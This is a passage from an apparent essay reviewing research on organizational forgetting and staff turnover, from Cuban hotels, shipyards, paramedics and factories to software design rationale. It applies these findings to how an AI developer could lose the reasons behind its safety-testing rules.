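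The best-known classification comes from Martin de Holan and Phillips (2004), in *Remembrance of Things Past?*, a multiple-case study of how companies in international alliances learn and forget. The names of the four kinds are in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, a companion article for managers that the two wrote with Thomas Lawrence. The classification depends on whether the organization meant to lose the knowledge, and on whether the knowledge was new or already established:

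| | New knowledge | Established knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Accidental** | Failure to capture | Memory decay |
| **Purposeful** | Avoiding bad habits | Unlearning |

Failure to capture happens when someone works out a better way to do a job but it never becomes part of how the organization works. Memory decay happens when an organization loses knowledge that was already in its routines or records. Unlearning means removing an established practice the organization no longer wants, and avoiding bad habits means stopping a new practice before it takes hold.

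### Seven hotels in Cuba

*The dynamics of knowledge in international strategic alliances*, Martin de Holan's doctoral thesis (2000), describes what appears to be the fieldwork behind the classification. In the 1990s Cuba was trying to earn foreign currency from tourism, and a state-owned conglomerate ran hotels together with foreign companies. Martin de Holan chose seven hotels, all new or newly reopened, including one with no foreign partner for comparison. The hotels operated under similar conditions but got very different results. He and his Cuban colleagues checked in as ordinary guests, returned repeatedly over more than two years, and held 78 interviews averaging about an hour. They also collected the hotels' own figures.

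The clearest loss of knowledge was in the kitchen and bars of one all-inclusive hotel. In early 1995, food and drink cost the hotel as much as $13 per guest per day. By April 1996 the cost had fallen to about $7, and the interviews suggested that quality had not suffered. The manager returned to his home country that spring. Costs then became erratic and rose to about $10.50 in December.

Martin de Holan found that the hotel's costs per guest weren't lower when it was full, so occupancy couldn't explain the rise in costs. Cumulative output couldn't explain it either, since by then the hotel had served more guests than ever. His explanation is that the manager had kept costs down by attending to every detail himself and the rest of the staff had never learned how, which would make this a failure to capture knowledge.

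A researcher with only the monthly figures might mistake the rise for gradual depreciation, although the likely cause was one man's departure. But the case isn't conclusive. According to the thesis, costs also rise when a chef serves lobster or sirloin, so a successor who planned more expensive menus could have produced similar figures without any loss of know-how.

An assistant cook at one of the hotels had tried to prevent this kind of loss by keeping a written recipe for everything. He said that anyone in his kitchen could cover for an absent colleague, and that if the company closed, "nothing will happen because everything is written down". The thesis doesn't report what happened when he left. *Organizational forgetting Part II*, a literature review, lists an unresolved contradiction in the research over whether written records and technology prevent the loss of knowledge or whether social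 networks do.

The thesis predates the four-way classification, so matching its other cases to the four kinds takes some judgement. Unlearning seems the right name for what the foreign managers wanted when they replaced local working habits with international standards. They didn't always try to persuade their employees. One entertainment manager said changing his employees' mentality would take years, so he gave them a method to follow instead. Martin de Holan observed that under such orders some employees copied the new practices without fully understanding their purpose.

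Avoiding bad habits can go wrong when strict rules stop good habits from spreading too. In the case closest to this, a housekeeping manager and one of the maids found what they thought was a better way to make the beds, but they couldn't use it because the company insisted on the manual. A manager who stops a new practice early also has little evidence of whether it was a bad one.

The hotels were too young to have much established knowledge to lose, so they are not a good example of memory decay. *In Praise of Organizational Forgetting* (Easterby-Smith and Lyles, 2011) describes a better one at the glassmaker Pilkington, which kept its old records in a storage room but lost much of its ability to use them. A barcode on each box identified the person who had deposited it, but nobody had kept a list of what was inside. To find anything, an employee had to know who was likely to have worked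 on it, and that person might have left years ago.

### When a firm wants to forget

Researchers usually trace the idea of purposeful forgetting to Bo Hedberg's 1981 chapter *How Organizations Learn and Unlearn*. Hedberg argued that knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so an organization has to discard old knowledge as well as add new knowledge. Sune and Fernandez (2009), in *Organizational Forgetting in Higher Education*, summarize the work that followed, whose central claim is that an organization must discard some routines, rules and policies before it can absorb better ones.

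Unlearning helps most when old knowledge gets in the way of new work, as when workers carry old habits over to a new product. The MIT Sloan Management Review article says firms should also deliberately forget bad habits picked up from alliance partners. Easterby-Smith and Lyles add that companies often keep up practices that no longer serve their strategy. They also warn that if managers move to new posts before their mistakes come to light, a readiness to forget the past can help them escape blame, and the company learns nothing from the error.

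Some researchers would not call deliberate loss forgetting. Broekema (2025), in *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context*, defines forgetting as unintentional, and others reserve the word "unlearning" for deliberate loss. The dispute is mostly about words, because both sides agree that deliberate and unintentional loss have different causes.

A more serious objection is that unlearning is hard to tell apart from ordinary change. Suppose an office replaces a paper form with an online one. An observer sees people switch to the new form but sees no separate event in which they unlearn the old one. They could probably still fill in the old form if asked. In that case, "unlearning" may just be another word for changing a procedure.

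Kluge and Gronau (2018), in *Intentional Forgetting in Organizations*, argue that people recall an old routine when something around them prompts it, such as a stack of paper forms on the desk. They argue that a firm can help its staff forget the routine by removing these prompts, which psychologists call retrieval cues. One could test this by comparing two offices that adopt an online form on the same day with the same training, where only one throws out its paper forms. If people in the other office go back to paper more often, the old routine must still have been competing with the new one, and getting rid of it was a separate step from learning its replacement.

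Kluge and Gronau put forward propositions but did not test them. A later review, *Recent findings on organizational unlearning and intentional forgetting research (2019–2022)*, criticizes the field for producing theories of unlearning much faster than it tests them. So the answer to the objection is reasonable, but there is not yet much evidence for it.

Even removing every cue may not destroy the knowledge. The *Handbook of Organizational Learning and Knowledge Management* describes how staff at the Hotel Lutetia in Paris hid its famous wine cellar from the German army, which requisitioned the hotel in the Second World War. They walled up the cellar door and hid or destroyed every copy of the wine list. The handbook treats this as a case of organizational forgetting, but the staff who built the wall presumably knew what was behind it. Purposeful forgetting of this kind can be reversed as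 long as someone who took part is still around and willing to talk.

### Making people forget misconduct

Most writers on unlearning assume that a firm discards knowledge to perform better. Mena, Rintamäki and colleagues (2016), in *On the Forgetting of Corporate Irresponsibility*, examine how a firm tries to make other people forget the harm it did, and call these efforts "forgetting work". Right after a scandal, the firm may try to influence how serious the scandal looks and who gets the blame. In later years it may silence the people who keep bringing the scandal up, or get rid of the documents, monuments and stories that remind everyone else.

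One of their examples is HealthSouth, an American hospital company whose chief executive, Richard Scrushy, was accused in 2003 of inflating profits by $1.4 billion. The new management took his name off the conference centre and removed all traces of him from the headquarters and the website. Australian steelmakers removed monuments to workers who had died in industrial accidents, during what they called redevelopment. In San Luis Obispo, California, managers at an oil site repeatedly told reporters there was no spill when there was a large one. Employees kept quiet about it for nearly forty years, partly because they feared punishment and partly because the subject had become taboo.

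Mena and colleagues built their theory from published cases like these, which show what firms did but not how well it worked. People might have lost interest in HealthSouth's accounts anyway, and they accept that memories of scandals fade on their own. The oil spill is also an odd case of forgetting, since the employees knew about it all along. But it's hard for an organization to learn from an event it can't talk about, and Mena and colleagues list a higher risk of a repeat among the possible harms.

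This matters for safety rules because a firm that hides an accident also hides the reason for any rule the accident led to. Firms may forget small accidents without hiding them. Mena and colleagues cite Peter Madsen's 2009 study of American coal mines, which found that mining firms remembered large disasters and that this memory helped somewhat to prevent accidents at other mines. The firms forgot smaller accidents much more quickly. If AI developers are similar, they will remember the reason for a rule better when it followed a public disaster than when it followed a worrying test result.

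### Forgetting that nobody intended

A reorganization can also make people stop sharing what they remember, even if nobody wants that. Foroughi and Al-Amoudi (2020), in *Collective forgetting in a changing organization*, studied a children's charity with about 100 employees in a large British city. Foroughi volunteered there in 2012, every day for six months and on and off for another six, and interviewed 28 people, including seven of the nine staff members who had been there for more than five years.

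The charity had reorganized to make its work more professional and to secure steady public funding. Afterwards, staff hardly ever told the stories they had once celebrated. Foroughi and Al-Amoudi give two explanations. Some memories had become "unusable", because they no longer helped anyone with their current work. Others were "uprooted", because the group of colleagues who used to share them had broken up or changed beyond recognition.

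They discuss an earlier study of an insurance company that shows how a memory becomes unusable. Employees there used to tell the career story of old Bob, a long-serving colleague, as a model for their own careers. Younger staff faced such different conditions that they could learn little from the story, so they had no reason to repeat it, even though it was still true and people still knew it.

Foroughi and Al-Amoudi call memories "silent" when individuals can still recall them but nobody passes them on. They wonder whether their own patient interest briefly gave the charity's staff a reason to tell the old stories again. If so, an organization can recover some of what it seems to have lost if it asks while the people who remember are still there. The evidence comes from one charity and concerns stories about the past more than technical knowledge. The fieldwork also began after the reorganization,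 so the researchers had to rely on people's accounts of how things used to be.

The charity doesn't fit neatly into the four-way classification. Its managers chose to reorganize but didn't intend to make anyone forget, so the loss counts as accidental. "Memory decay" is the closest of the four names, but it suggests gradual loss over time, and a management decision caused much of the loss here.

### Four ways to lose one safety rule

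A hypothetical safety rule shows how the four kinds differ. Under this rule, a developer must test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon before releasing it, and the testers must use a version that has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. The second requirement exists because a model in an early test looked harmless when it refused to answer, and someone discovered only later how much it knew. The drafters considered letting testers try to trick the ordinary version into answering, but decided that a failed attempt would prove too little.

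For two years everyone on the testing team knows this story. The team then loses it through memory decay, as the people who ran the early test leave and new staff have no reason to open the folder that holds their write-up. The team still follows the rule, but the new testers see it only as a slow and expensive step.

A failure to capture might happen during the latest round of tests. One tester notices that the special version makes more mistakes than the ordinary one, so its scores understate the danger. She corrects the scores by hand and mentions this to a colleague over lunch, but doesn't write it down. After she leaves for another job, the next team reports the uncorrected scores.

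Now suppose the developer finds what looks like a better way to measure a model's knowledge. It drops the old requirement and deletes the old test scripts so that nobody goes back to them out of habit. This unlearning is sensible if the people who decide on it know about the early test and check that the new method would have caught the problem. If memory decay has already erased the reason for the requirement, they won't know to check, and they may remove a protection they still need because they think it is outdated.

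To avoid a bad habit, the developer has to notice it early. Say it hires a contractor to help test models, and the contractor's staff tend to stop once a model gets a few questions wrong. Some of the developer's own testers start to do the same. A manager notices within a couple of weeks and makes them finish every question.

In the example of memory decay, the developer kept the rule and lost only the reason, so an inspector who checked only whether the testers had followed the rule would find nothing wrong. The four-way classification doesn't separate losing a rule from losing the reason for it, but other researchers do. Easterby-Smith and Lyles distinguish between losing a routine and losing its original rationale. Broekema, who writes about organizations that respond to crises, notes that people may forget why a protocol exists or when it applies.

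Broekema also suggests that the risk of forgetting should be low when one unit learns a lesson, stores it and applies it, and high when a different unit handles each step. At an AI developer, a safety team might learn the lesson, a policy team might keep the document and a product team might have to apply it. Broekema's prediction is reasonable, but the article is conceptual and doesn't test it.

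The classification does not include a speed for any of the four kinds of forgetting. Despite its name, "memory decay" can be sudden, since Pilkington could lose the use of a box of records on the day its depositor retired. Broekema treats the difference between sudden and gradual loss as a separate question and says researchers need to better understand the role of time.

Production studies have the opposite weakness, because they estimate how fast knowledge is lost but don't identify the kind of loss. According to Sune and Fernandez, for example, the pizza stores kept 47.4 percent of their stock of knowledge from the beginning of a month to the end, but that figure doesn't separate established know-how that faded from new tricks that nobody had passed on. Few researchers have tried to combine the two approaches. Mariano, Casey and Olivera (2020), in *Organizational forgetting Part I*, found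 the literature scattered across fields that use different methods.

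## Whether knowledge leaves with the people who hold it

Production records can show that a firm got worse at its work, but they seldom show whether staff departures were the cause. The cause matters a lot for employers with high turnover, including some AI developers. A firm whose know-how is mostly in people's heads loses it about as fast as it replaces them, while a firm that keeps it mostly in machines, procedures and files could replace most of its staff and carry on much as before. Researchers have studied this question in shipyards, ambulance companies and factories, and have reached different conclusions.

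### Hiring and firing in the shipyards

Argote, Beckman and Epple tested the effect of turnover in their 1990 study of the Liberty ships. The yards were always hiring and losing workers, so turnover was an obvious possible cause of the rapid forgetting. They added the hiring rate (new workers as a share of the workforce) and the separation rate (the share who quit or lost their jobs) to their equation.

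If the yards had lost know-how only when workers left, output would have been lower in months with many departures. The separation rate would have accounted for those losses, and λ would have risen towards 1. But neither rate had a significant effect, and λ was still only 0.70 a month. The yards appear to have been forgetting quickly for some reason other than turnover.

Argote and her colleagues pointed out that the yards had standardized production jobs and designed them to need little skill. New workers could presumably learn these jobs fast. The researchers thought turnover might still matter in other kinds of organization. The later study of pizza stores couldn't confirm an effect of turnover either, as López and Suñé note, although the researchers who ran it suspected that high turnover was one cause of the forgetting.

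Another possibility is that the two rates measure the wrong thing. A yard that loses ten welders it hired last month has the same separation rate as a yard of the same size that loses ten foremen who have been there since the first ship. A researcher can't tell these cases apart without knowing who left and how much experience they had, and the shipyard totals don't include that information.

### Following each paramedic

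David and Brachet used the records of about 613,000 ambulance runs in Mississippi to reconstruct what each paramedic had done and when. They measured performance on runs from 2001 onwards as the time from when the crew was alerted to when it reached the hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Shorter times are generally better for the patient, and contracts between municipalities and ambulance companies almost always set standards for them.

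Dispatchers send the nearest available ambulance, so a company can't save its best crews for the hardest cases. This removes a common problem in studies of experience, where the most experienced people get different work from everyone else. David and Brachet also ran their analysis on the time between the emergency call and the alert to the crew, which paramedics can't influence. They found no sign of learning or forgetting in that interval, which makes it less likely that their method finds such effects where none exist.

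They began by ignoring the individual records and estimating a single λ for all of a company's experience, as earlier researchers had done. Then they divided the experience in two. One part came from paramedics who still worked for the company and the other from those who had left, and each part could fade at its own rate. The results, with λ measured per quarter, were:

| Whose experience | λ per quarter | Half-life | Left after a year |
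|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, with a single rate | 0.699 | 5.8 months | 24% |
| Paramedics who stayed | 0.771 | 8.0 months | 35% |
| Paramedics who left | 0.369 | 2.1 months | 2% |

The rate for leavers is above zero, so their experience kept helping the company for a while after they left, perhaps because they had taught their colleagues something or shaped how people worked. But nearly all of the benefit was gone within a year. The estimate for leavers is imprecise, plausibly from about 0.22 to 0.51, but even 0.51 would leave only 7 percent of the benefit after a year. For stayers, the plausible range leaves between 27 and 46 percent.

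Turnover accounts for more than half of the loss. If a paramedic whose past work is worth 100 runs of experience stays, the company still has the equivalent of 77 runs a quarter later. If she leaves and a complete beginner replaces her, it has 37. Of the 63 runs' worth lost, 23 would have faded anyway, so her departure accounts for the other 40, or 64 percent. David and Brachet make a small adjustment for the value of new recruits' work and arrive at 62 percent.

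They describe this as the share of organizational forgetting due to turnover, which is easy to misread because the calculation assumes that the company replaces the paramedic. In an ordinary quarter most people stay, so turnover should account for a smaller share of what the company forgets. The first two rows of the table give a rough idea of how much smaller. If nobody had left, λ would presumably have been 0.771, a loss of 23 percent a quarter, while the single rate implies a loss of 30 percent. By that comparison, departures caused only about a quarter of the forgetting. A departure greatly reduces the company's stock of experience, but most of the forgetting at these companies may have occurred among people who stayed.

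The paramedics who stayed lost skill partly through lack of practice. For each extra day since a paramedic's last run for an injured patient, the next such run took about one second longer. David and Brachet found little evidence that experience with strokes, cardiac arrests and other medical emergencies made paramedics any faster with injuries, so a paramedic could be busy every day and still get out of practice with injured patients.

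These losses had little effect on performance. According to David and Brachet, a paramedic with 50 percent more experience completes a run roughly 40 seconds faster. On their learning curve, a paramedic who lost three-quarters of her experience would take about two minutes longer on a 36-minute run.

David and Brachet also checked whether the older method, which uses hiring and separation rates, would have detected the effect of turnover. When they compared companies with one another, those with high turnover looked much slower, probably because small companies tend to have higher turnover rates and are common in rural areas, where drives are longer. When they compared each area only with itself over time, the effect of separations disappeared, and λ was 0.699 whether or not they included the two rates.

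That is much the same null result as in the shipyards, but at these companies the individual records show that departures did a lot of damage. The shipyard result is therefore weak evidence that turnover is harmless. Turnover could still have been harmless in the shipyards, since paramedics use much more judgement than workers in standardized production jobs.

For comparison with their own overall result, David and Brachet report that about 60 percent of experience was left after a year at Lockheed, and 35 percent in the Liberty shipyards on Thompson's figures. The shipyards may therefore have forgotten faster than Lockheed, even after Thompson's corrections. But keeping 35 percent after a year means losing about 8 percent a month, which is faster than the 3 to 6 percent that Hidalgo attributes to Thompson.

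### Turnover in simple jobs

Turnover may do little harm when jobs are simple. At Ford, turnover reached 370 percent a year in 1913, and Henry Ford responded by introducing a wage of five dollars a day. The economists Raff and Summers, who studied the episode, thought the jobs were so menial that high turnover was unlikely to have cost the company much.

Moon, Bergemann and colleagues (2019), in *Manufacturing Productivity with Worker Turnover*, tested this on a modern equivalent, factories in China that assembled a smartphone on 44 production lines. Their records covered 52,214 workers between September 2014 and June 2015. Each worker repeated a task that took 20 to 30 seconds, and test equipment checked the result. Turnover exceeded 300 percent a year, equivalent to replacing the whole workforce more than three times annually.

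In weeks when turnover in one of the three factory buildings was one percentage point higher, the building produced 3.8 percent fewer phones. When a building started the week with 1 percent fewer workers, it produced only about 0.36 percent fewer phones. One point of turnover was therefore associated with as large a drop in output as starting the week with roughly 10 percent fewer workers, which is far more than the smaller workforce alone could explain.

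Some of this link may run in the other direction. Workers there earned much of their pay through overtime, and Moon and colleagues report that turnover responded to pay. A building with less work would offer less overtime, and more of its workers might quit. The analysis of individual lines faced similar problems. For example, managers slowed a line down when something went wrong, and they might avoid taking workers away from a line that was already struggling. The researchers therefore used changes unrelated to a particular line's troubles, such as new forecasts of demand for the phone and turnover in the other buildings.

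Moon and colleagues also avoided the weakness of plain turnover rates by measuring the share of a line's total experience that left. If the workers on a line have 1,000 weeks of experience between them and someone with 30 weeks leaves, the line loses 3 percent. For the output of whole buildings, however, a simple count of departures gave similar results, perhaps because few people stayed long enough to become much more experienced than the rest. In half of the weekly records, the worker had been with the manufacturer for 74 days or less.

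Small mistakes add up on a line like this because each phone passes through more than sixty stations. If each of sixty stations gets 99.9 percent of its phones right, 94 percent of phones get through all of them without a mistake. If each gets 99.8 percent right, only 89 percent do. A loss of skill that a supervisor would hardly notice at any one station can therefore ruin about one more phone in twenty if it happens at all of them.

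The published version of the study (2023) concludes that turnover made it harder for people on a line to coordinate because it weakened their relationships and knowledge sharing. It estimates that turnover added $206–274 million in direct costs from defective phones alone. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Why employee turnover costs more than you think*, Ken Moon said the change is disruptive even when an equally experienced worker fills the gap: "That person who left has some knowledge that's not easily replaced."

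If Moon is right, even a careful count of experience can miss part of the loss. Two people who have worked side by side for months know each other's pace and habits. When one of them leaves, much of that knowledge stops being useful, even to the one who stays. An equation that counts only weeks of experience would show no loss if the replacement had worked just as long on another line.

*When does employee turnover matter?* (Hong, 2025) predicts that turnover will be less disruptive in centralized agencies and where tasks are standardized, because the structure of the organization then retains knowledge of how to do the work. The paper applies this theory to information technology projects in the US federal government. Argote and her colleagues used the same idea to explain the shipyards. Consistent with the theory, Arthur (1994), which Moon and colleagues cite, found that turnover directly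 affected performance only where workers had a lot of discretion over how to do their tasks.

The smartphone factories are evidence against a strong version of this theory. A 25-second task with an automatic check at the end is about as standardized as work gets, and turnover was still expensive. Standardization may well reduce the damage from each departure, but when turnover is 300 percent a year, the remaining damage adds up.

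### Losses that come in steps

If knowledge leaves with people, a firm should lose it in steps as they resign, whereas a λ of 0.9 a month describes a smooth decline of one-tenth each month. *Turnover-induced Forgetting and its Impact on Productivity* (2013), a later article by López and Suñé, reports that forgetting was "entirely episodic" and occurred when staff changed abruptly.

López and Suñé's earlier paper gives an example of such episodes, using shift-by-shift records from a cod-cutting line. Efficiency was measured against the company's own standard times, so a value of 1 meant that the workers were exactly as fast as management expected. Efficiency was above 1.2 with only permanent staff on the line, fell to about 0.8 after temporary workers arrived, and dropped again each time another one joined. When almost all the temporary workers had left, the line was again faster than the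 standard, even though it now had five or six people instead of three.

The quick recovery is further evidence that the company had only diluted its experience. The episodes therefore show that a change of staff can affect performance within a shift or two, but they don't show that knowledge left the company.

A single λ can hide steps like these. Suppose a five-person team loses nobody for eleven months, then loses two people with half of its experience in the twelfth. A researcher with annual figures might estimate that the team loses about 6 percent of its experience every month. That rate would be far too high until the twelfth month, when it would be far too low. For a small team, asking who is likely to leave next may be more useful than estimating an average rate.

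### A second shift with fewer defects than the first

In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) found something quite different at a car plant. The plant had just redesigned its car and reorganized production around teams, so in many ways it was starting again. Over a year, its computers recorded several hundred operations on each of nearly 200,000 cars, and any problems that occurred.

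In mid-August, when production began in earnest, the average car had about 70 defects. Eight weeks later it had about 20, a fall of roughly 70 percent, although the paper's introduction gives the fall as more than 80 percent. By the end of the model year the average was around 10. Inspectors who examined randomly chosen finished cars found a similar improvement in the first months, so the decline wasn't just due to workers no longer reporting problems.

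Seven weeks after the first shift started, the company added a second shift at the plant, made up of new workers who had prepared on the line by watching the first shift work for a week. This was an unusually direct test of where the know-how was. The second shift had slightly fewer defects than the first from the beginning, and over the year its defect rate was about 5 to 10 percent lower. If the improvement had been in the heads of the first-shift workers, the second shift should have started with far more defects.

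The second shift did better than the first. Levitt and colleagues point out that the week the new workers spent watching can't fully explain this, because even a perfect transfer of knowledge would only have made the second shift as good as the first. They conclude that much of what the plant learned had become part of its equipment and organization.

They also describe how this could happen. Each team had a whiteboard where workers wrote down problems with the production process. About every two weeks, managers fixed whatever they could at a reasonable cost. Suppose a worker notices that a bolt is hard to reach and the managers give that station a longer wrench. Everyone who works there afterwards benefits, including people who have never heard of the problem.

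About a fifth of the stations produced more than 80 percent of the defects, and the bad stations tended to be the same on both shifts. In a given week, nearly two-thirds of the stations in the worst fifth on the first shift were also in the worst fifth on the second. The two shifts had different workers, so here too the cause must often have been something other than the workers, such as the tools, the parts or the way managers ran the station.

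Levitt and colleagues also found that defects rose when more workers were absent, but the effect was small. They estimate that average defects would have been about 1 percent lower if the plant had kept absences at the level of its better weeks.

However, a plant can cope with absences more easily than with resignations. An absent worker usually comes back, and team members at this plant rotated through one another's tasks, so a colleague could cover. The second shift doesn't test the effect of departures either, because the first shift was still there, and so presumably were most of the managers and engineers who had fixed the problems on the whiteboards. The study shows that new line workers could do well without months of experience of their own, but not that the plant could have managed without the people who understood why the line worked as it did.

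Knowledge in equipment and organization might also fade. When Levitt and colleagues allowed for forgetting, they estimated that the plant lost 3 to 7 percent of its experience every week, which would leave between 3 and 20 percent after a 45-week model year. This loss is much faster than at Lockheed. But adding forgetting to the equation hardly improved its fit, and the estimate from the weekly data is consistent with no forgetting.

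New products, which the equation leaves out, may explain some of the apparent loss, as they did at Lockheed. The plant introduced a second version of the car in December and a third in March, and each started with a high defect rate. The first version also had almost 30 percent more defects while the plant was starting production of the third.

The car workers' employer could probably do more with what its workers learned than the paramedics' employers could. A car company can turn a worker's discovery into a better tool. When a paramedic gets better at judging which treatment can wait until the hospital, her employer often has no tool to improve, so the skill stays with her. David and Brachet warn against applying their results to work that people do jointly. They also note that ambulance companies can't match people to tasks, which weakens one way a firm might compensate for lost skill.

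It is harder to explain why turnover mattered so much in the smartphone factories, since those were assembly lines too. One reason may be that Levitt and colleagues measured absences, while Moon and colleagues measured departures, which occurred at a rate few employers experience. Both findings can also be true, because equipment may hold most of the know-how on an assembly line, but the small part that people hold can still be expensive to lose when a phone has to pass through sixty stations.

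### Which stores of knowledge last longest

*Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* (Agrawal and Muthulingam, 2015) compares different stores of knowledge more directly, using 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer. More than 16 percent of the quality gains from ordinary production experience disappeared every year, compared with 13 percent of the gains from the improvement projects.

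At these rates, half of the gains from experience disappear in about four years, and half of the gains from projects in five. These half-lives aren't directly comparable with the much shorter ones in other studies, because they describe lost quality gains rather than a lost stock of knowledge.

The suppliers lost less when the knowledge was in technology than when it was in routines or in people. For example, a supplier that keeps drilling a hole on the wrong side of a part could install a clamp that accepts the part only the right way round, add a check to the operators' procedure, or train the operators to spot the mistake. Given these results, the clamp would probably last longest. A busy operator can skip a check, and a trained operator can move to another job, but the clamp works the same way on every shift until someone removes it.

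This fits what happened at the car plant, where the second shift benefited from fixes it had no part in making. The results for routines are less encouraging, and routines are more like what an office could use than a clamp is. The study did not test written records separately, so, like the study of the architectural engineering firm, it doesn't show how well documents preserve knowledge on their own.

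The kind of project also mattered. Gains from projects to improve a production process faded, while gains from quality assurance projects did not. This may be because quality assurance usually involves regular checks, which give people a reason to keep using what they know, while an improved process can slip back unnoticed.

Agrawal advised companies to revisit old fixes from time to time, even when all seems well. In a University of Illinois News Bureau release, he said one reason gains disappear is that the original improvements may no longer be valid after a supplier changes its products or the way it makes them. In such a case the supplier may not have forgotten anything, since a clamp, for example, can still work perfectly but fit a part that the supplier no longer makes.

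Gerlach and Lange argue that knowledge stored in machine-learning models ages too, which would make them a less dependable store than older, rule-based software. A factory might train a model on thousands of photographs to recognize bad welds. If the factory later changes its steel or its lighting, the model may start to miss bad welds even though the model itself has not changed. Rule-based software can also go out of date, but an engineer can read its rules and see which one no longer applies. With a trained model, someone first has to notice the bad welds it missed, and a factory that let its experienced inspectors go when it installed the model may have nobody left who can do that.

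## Whether findings about production skill apply to the reasons behind a rule

Production researchers measure labour hours, costs, defects or the length of an ambulance run. These figures show how well people do a job, but not whether anyone can explain why a step exists.

Estimates based on production records can understate or overstate how much an organization has forgotten about the reasons for its rules. Suppose a shipyard requires welders to start each seam in the middle and work outwards because an early hull cracked when they did it the other way. Ten years later, every welder still follows the rule, but nobody remembers the crack. Hours per ship haven't changed, so λ hasn't either, even though the yard has lost the reason. If the yard instead replaced all its welders but kept the engineer who wrote the rule, hours would rise and λ would fall, but the engineer would still know the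 reason.

Broekema allows for this difference by treating a loss of understanding as separate from a loss of skills or practices. The article also distinguishes two depths of forgetting. In single-loop forgetting, an organization loses a technique for reaching its goals, as when it abandons a protocol for regular quality checks. In double-loop forgetting, it loses the assumptions and goals behind what it does, as when a new executive board doesn't know the rationale for a strategy it inherited. The reasoning behind a policy is mostly this deeper kind of knowledge, which production records barely measure.

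### Why reasons might fade faster

People practise a skill whenever they do the work, but they can follow a rule every day without thinking about the reason for it. They need the reason only when somebody questions the rule, asks for an exception or proposes a change. Paramedics got slower with injured patients after a gap of days or weeks, whereas a reason can easily go unused for years.

People also notice a lost skill sooner than a forgotten reason. If a welder's work gets worse, seams fail inspection and the foreman finds out that week. A team that has forgotten why a rule exists looks like one that remembers until something tests the rule. In *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?*, gains from quality assurance projects did not fade, perhaps because regular checks kept the knowledge in use. A company could regularly check whether its staff can still explain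 its rules, but ordinary work doesn't prompt it to.

Fewer people may know the reason for a rule than have a given production skill. A shipyard with 200 welders loses half a percent of them when one leaves. If three people drafted a rule and only one remembers why they rejected an alternative, the organization can lose that part of the reasoning when that person resigns.

### Why reasons might last longer

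On the other hand, people can write a reason down. A new engineer could read a page about the cracked hull and understand the welding rule in five minutes, but reading can't replace years of practice at welding.

The engineer who wrote a rule can also explain it after she leaves the yard, whereas a welder who has left no longer does the yard's welding. She may even have published her reasons in an article. Asking her works only if she is willing to talk and remembers accurately, and people who explain an old decision may make it sound tidier than it was.

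Broekema suggests that staff turnover may do less damage to lessons in formal policy documents, but warns that complex lessons are difficult or even impossible to capture in writing. The cracked hull is easier to describe than how much weight a policy's drafters gave to an ambiguous test result, or what would have changed their minds. Broekema thinks storytelling can help, because colleagues who have heard how and why the organization learned a lesson may remember it after the people who were there have left.

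Much therefore depends on whether people record their reasons at the time, which researchers have studied in software engineering.

### What software engineers write down

Software is a useful comparison because a design choice can stay in a program long after the person who made it has left. An engineer who wants to change it may then not know the reasons for it, much like someone amending an old policy. Software researchers call the loss of this reasoning "knowledge vaporization", a term that *One Size Fits All?* (2026) traces to Jansen and Bosch.

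Tang, Ali Babar and colleagues (2008), in *A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale*, asked 81 software designers and architects how often they used various kinds of reasons and how often they documented them. The respondents had worked in the industry for 17 years on average. The table gives the share who chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale from "never" to "always":

| Kind of reason | Often use it | Often document it |
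|---|---|---|
| Constraints on the design | 88% | 83% |
| Assumptions | 64% | 79% |
| Benefits | 85% | 69% |
| Trade-offs between alternatives | 64% | 49% |
| Confidence that the design would work | 85% | 47% |
| Weaknesses | 56% | 36% |

These architects were much more likely to record the constraints on a design than its weaknesses. About 43 percent often documented the designs they had discarded, while 36 percent seldom or never did. If policy writers behave similarly, the alternatives they rejected will often be missing from the record. About 60 percent of the respondents cited a lack of time or money as a reason for not documenting, and only 10 percent said that documenting wasn't useful.

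The true figures may be lower. Tang and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, who passed the invitation on, and 547 invitations produced the 81 usable responses. People who care about documentation were probably more likely to reply, and respondents reported their own behavior.

Records of code changes allow a more direct count. Many programmers use Git, which stores each change (a "commit") with a message that can explain it. For *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* (2022), Tian, Zhang and colleagues read almost 1,600 messages from five popular open-source projects. About 44 percent lacked a description of the change, the reason for it, or both. The share without a reason may have been lower, since some of these messages may have lacked only the description.

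Tian and colleagues used a fairly generous standard. They didn't require a reason for an obvious change, such as correcting a typo, and they accepted a link to a discussion in place of an explanation. If the link stops working, a later reader may be unable to find the reason.

Programmers working on Linux, the open-source operating system, give reasons for their changes far more often. In *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel*, Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2024) examined about 400 commits (recorded code changes) from 2005 to 2022 to the component that shuts down a program when a computer runs out of memory. They found that 98.9 percent gave a reason. In *CoMRAT* (2025), the same researchers used software to label the messages for four other parts of Linux and found reasons in 85 to 94 percent of commits.

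Dhaouadi and colleagues chose the first component as a best case, because Linux developers are expected to explain their motives and its commit messages were known to be good. They also counted a single word such as "fix" or "cleanup" as implying a reason, so their figures aren't strictly comparable with Tian's, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that expectations matter a lot. *18 Million Links in Commit Messages* (2023) notes that open-source projects struggle to enforce rules about messages because they depend on volunteers, so a company should find it easier with its own employees.

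For bigger choices, a software team can write an architecture decision record, a short document that describes a decision, its context and its consequences. According to *DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs* (2025), few teams have adopted the practice, and writing the records takes extra effort just when architects are busy with the design. *Lore* (2026) adds that the records routinely go out of date because someone has to update them separately from the code. One architect in Tang's survey had seen this so often that they tended to distrust old documentation.

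Decision records also leave out small choices, such as how one part of a program handles errors. *Lore* describes these choices as far more numerous and the most commonly lost. In a safety framework, choosing 200 readers instead of 50 is probably a decision of this size. A company could publish a long explanation of its whole approach and still have no record of where that number came from.

There is less evidence on what happens when the reasons are missing. *One Size Fits All?* lists three harms: engineers break design rules, keep maintaining obsolete decisions, and are less able to reuse parts of a design. *Structuring Software Architecture Project Memories* argues that project records often cover what a team built and how, but not why, and that this makes maintenance expensive. In *Software Architecture Decision-Making Practices and Challenges* (2016), an industrial case study, three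 architects reported that they had difficulty revisiting the reasons for a design. These arguments and complaints are plausible, but they are not measurements of the harm.

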